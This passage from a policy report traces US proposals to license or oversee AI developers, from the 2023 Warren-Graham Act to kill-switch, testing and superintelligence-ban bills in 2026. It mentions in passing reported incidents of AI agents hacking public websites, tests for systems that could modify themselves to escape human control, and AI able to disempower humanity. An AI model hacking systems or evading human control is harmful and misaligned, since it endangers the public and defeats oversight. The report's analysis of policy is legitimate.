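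The Act would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, show that it is safe or have an independent auditor examine it. It had no capability threshold or limit based on the computing power used in training. Lenhart noted that it also would not have made platforms disclose their training data or give outside researchers access, although the Commission's staff would have had broad powers to monitor companies.

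The Act's general rules would have affected AI products more than the provisions that mention AI. Lenhart gave several examples. The operator of a dominant chatbot might have had to tell users when the chatbot blocked a prompt, because the transparency rules required platforms to give notice when they restricted content. Google might have been barred from making apps that use its language model run faster on its own Android phones, or from selling access to the model only to customers who also bought other cloud services. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have had to spin off their cloud businesses, because the Act restricted companies from competing with businesses that depended on their platforms.

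These would have been serious interventions in the AI market. Forcing Microsoft to sell its cloud business, for example, would have changed OpenAI's main source of computing power. But these interventions concern who profits from AI and on what terms.

### Smaller developers and nonprofits

A developer too small to need a license would still have had to follow the Act's privacy rules, which were the only ones that extended beyond dominant platforms, according to the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Tracker*. These rules applied to companies that handle personal data and also required them to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act would have barred a small chatbot company from designing its product in a way likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury. Lenhart compared these duties to the risk assessments that many AI policy advocates want, though the Act does not explicitly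 require an assessment.

For an AI startup, this part of the Act would have mattered more than the license. It would also have covered some of the harms now associated with chatbots, such as a companion app that worsens a teenager's depression. Its link to personal data is a weakness, because a developer that published a model and collected no data from the people who downloaded it might have had no duty.

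Lenhart found it unclear whether the bill would cover nonprofits, which build many open-source AI tools. The privacy rules mainly cover organizations subject to the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the FTC lacks full authority over nonprofits. Other privacy bills avoid the problem by naming nonprofits. The gap would have been smaller for OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled in 2023, because the Act also covers anyone who controls a covered company. The nonprofit parent would have come under the rules through its commercial subsidiary. An independent nonprofit with no such subsidiary might not have been covered.

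The Act also exempts companies from the privacy rules when they handle personal data for a government. An AI contractor doing that work would therefore have had no duty of care under those rules, although Graham had ended his questioning at the hearing by asking about military AI.

### Size or risk

Lenhart's main reservation was that the Act did not classify technologies by risk. Many supporters of licensing would instead identify risky uses, such as hiring decisions and facial recognition, and require approval for any tool used for them. That system would cover a small company that sells a biased hiring tool, while the Act's license would not. But the cost of approval could keep new companies out of the market. The Act avoids that problem by licensing only companies that are already dominant, which Lenhart counted in its favor.

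She had not decided whether she supported licensing. She was glad that drugs and medical devices need approval before sale, but pointed out that online platforms serve endless combinations of industries and uses and keep changing after release. An agency would need expertise from across the government to judge these platforms.

Regulating risky uses is also different from regulating risky capabilities. A list of uses would cover a simple program that sorts job applications but could miss a general-purpose model not yet put to a listed use. Altman's threshold, which is based on capabilities, would do the reverse. A size test would not reliably cover either, but it is much easier to apply, because counting users and looking up a share price is simpler than measuring what a model can do.

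The license in the Act therefore had little in common with the one discussed at the hearing:

| | Proposal at the hearing | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | AI companies. Graham set no minimum; Altman wanted a capability threshold | Operators of dominant platforms, whether or not they develop AI |
| Test for entry | Graham named none; Altman and Marcus wanted safety reviews | None for US companies; a national security review for foreign ones |
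| Ground for revocation | Graham named none; Altman linked it to safety standards | Repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct, weighed with any failure to address its causes |

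## What became of the bill and of federal AI licensing

The U.S. Senate record lists only one action on the Act, on 27 July 2023, when the Senate read it twice and referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The record lists no hearing, no vote and no sponsors besides Warren and Graham. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. It has no known House companion, and neither senator is known to have reintroduced it.

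Neither sponsor is known to have explained publicly why the bill stalled, so the reasons have to be inferred. A lack of allies is a more likely cause than hostile committee leaders, since Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, and Graham, its senior Republican, both wanted an agency. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and this one never gained a third sponsor. Welch and Bennet, who also wanted a digital regulator, had their own bill. An expensive new agency would have been hard to get through the Republican-controlled House. The Act also combined competition, privacy, speech and foreign ownership rules, so a senator who liked one part could easily object to another.

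### Graham's later record

Graham kept attacking technology companies after 2023, but he put more effort into exposing them to lawsuits than into licensing them. At a Judiciary Committee hearing on child safety in January 2024, he told Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and four other chief executives, "You have blood on your hands." That year he also signed the letter asking Schumer to support a specialized regulator. In December 2025 he and Durbin introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law.

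Repealing Section 230 would help the mother in Graham's 2023 example, because the company could no longer use the law to have her case dismissed. Repeal would do less about AI, since Section 230 may never have protected chatbot developers, and a right to sue does not let the government examine a model before its release.

Graham cast only one recorded vote on AI regulation in this period, and it is little evidence of his views. In 2025 Republicans put a pause on state AI laws into their main budget bill, which Graham helped steer through the Senate as chair of the Budget Committee. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause, and Graham voted with the majority. Because the result was so lopsided, it is unclear whether he supported state regulation or simply wanted the budget bill to pass.

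Graham died on 11 July 2026, after what his office called a "brief and sudden illness" (McDaniel and Grisales, *Sen. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, Trump ally and foreign policy hawk*, 2026). There is no known statement from him in 2026 about licensing AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Lindsey Graham, defense hawk and four-term senator, dead at 71* (2026), he was due to become the top Republican on the Judiciary Committee in the next Congress. That post might have given him another chance to promote the Act in the committee where it had stalled, although he had shown no sign of planning to.

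His sister, Darline Graham, took over the seat and won the Republican runoff in August (CBS News, *Sen. Darline Graham projected to win runoff*). She lost the November election to Democrat Annie Andrews (Lee, *Annie Andrews Flips South Carolina Senate Seat in Stunning Upset*, 2026).

### Licensing after the May 2023 hearing

The idea of licensing AI developers outlasted Graham's bill. On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law that called for an independent licensing body. It would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

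The framework was much closer than the Act to what Graham had described in May, since it applied to AI developers and set conditions related to safety. It was also a change for Hawley, who had warned at the hearing that companies usually capture their regulators. To address that worry, the framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. It also kept his proposal for a right to sue and stated that Section 230 should not protect AI companies. But it was a one-page outline, and the two senators did not turn its licensing proposal into a bill.

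In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three other senators proposed a narrower license. It would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and reviewers would consider only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Licenses would come in tiers, so a low-risk model could be free for anyone to download, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. This handles open models better than revocation does, because the regulator would decide before anyone had a copy how widely a model could spread.

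Altman turned against requiring approval before release. He returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, asked how much harm a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would do. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could reject a heavy-handed system and still accept a light one. But the drug and power plant licenses he had held up as examples to follow in 2023 require prior approval, and in 2025 he did not tell Cruz that he still wanted a version of that for the most capable models. By September 2026, according to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Altman was again among the executives calling for more government oversight, along with Elon Musk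 and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though more oversight does not necessarily mean licensing.

Hawley and Blumenthal also moved away from licensing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Altman had told Ossoff that a threshold based on the amount of computing would be the easiest to set. Developers would have to take part in the program and hand over information on request, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying.

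Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a guide to the bill, notes that the program would have to assess systems that can work alone for long periods, match people at most mental tasks and possibly modify themselves to escape human control. The bill would make participation a condition of release, which resembles a license, but the department could not refuse a model because it had performed badly. The government would know about the danger, but a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test.

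The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it still had not received a vote a year later. In a letter to congressional leaders in September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents hacked public websites (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

### The proposals of 2026

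The letter came during the most intense discussion of AI regulation in Congress since the May 2023 hearing. Earlier that month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of several large AI companies then called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but doubted they would do so quickly.

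The proposal with the most powerful backers was a draft by Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking such steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

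The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power would go, and the reports do not say that the commerce secretary would hold it. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

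Under the draft, a company could release a model without a license unless the government stopped it, whereas Graham's proposal would require the government's approval first. The difference matters most when a regulator is short of staff, as Blumenthal feared an AI agency would be. A model that the agency had no time to review would stay off the market under a licensing system, but would be released if the agency only had the power to block it. The draft is therefore less likely to delay useful products but more likely to let a dangerous one through.

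The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. In 2025, the Senate voted almost unanimously against a pause on such laws. Unlike that pause, the draft would at least replace the state laws with a federal duty of care.

By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

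A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to build a "kill switch" that a person could use to turn off an AI system. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Under this bill, no one would need permission to release a model, and a shutdown order would not close the company. The order could work much faster than revoking a license under the Act, but neither would affect open models that people had already downloaded. John Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses in 2023 for specific rules, had his own kill switch bill in the Senate, but an attempt to advance it failed in September (Lower, *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, 2026).

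Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, made the proposal closest to Graham's. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti reported that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

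Besides requiring licenses, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is broad enough that lawyers could argue over whether some current models already meet it. A developer whose model met it could not get a license, however good its safety case.

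Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The summary does not explain that phrase, but it would describe license revocation under the Act well. Warren and Graham intended revocation for repeated lawbreaking, while Sanders and Casar would apply their penalty to any company that tried to evade the ban or the pause.

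The department would be a cabinet-level agency, which Marcus had recommended in 2023. The president can fire a cabinet secretary at will, so approval of a model could depend on who was in the White House. An advisory board of experts would offer independent advice, but the summary gives it no power to overrule the department. The Commission in the Warren-Graham bill was meant to be more independent, though Trump v. Slaughter has removed much of that advantage.

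| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Permission needed before release? | How the government could stop a company or model | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, May 2023 | A new agency | Yes | Revoke the license | Never drafted in this form |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, 2023 | An independent oversight body | Yes | Withhold a license if the developer did not meet its conditions | No licensing bill followed |
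| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Department of Energy | No, but developers must join a testing program | Fine developers that release a model without complying | In committee; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, 2026 | Commerce secretary for proof and audits; unsettled for blocking | No | Block a release, subject to challenge in court | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |
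| Lieu and Moran's bill, 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | No | Order a shutdown in an emergency | No House action expected before the November election |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, after an initial pause | Refuse approval, or impose the "corporate death penalty" | Unveiled 23 September 2026; long odds |

Democrats continued to publish plans in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had released a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat offered a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, as Hawley had wanted in 2023.

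### The White House position

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, but he did not require them to get a license. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

In a social media post on 14 September 2026 that Solender quotes, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also said that day that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to mean that he might not sign a bill with new rules.

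His tone later softened. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A kill switch or a testing program might count as a guardrail, but a license that the government could refuse or revoke would almost certainly count as robust regulation.

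Republican leaders in Congress were divided. Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act before a recess lasting past the election. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported late that month that the only measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about AI's effect on electricity bills.

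As of December 2026, the United States has no federal license for AI developers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, as the Act did.
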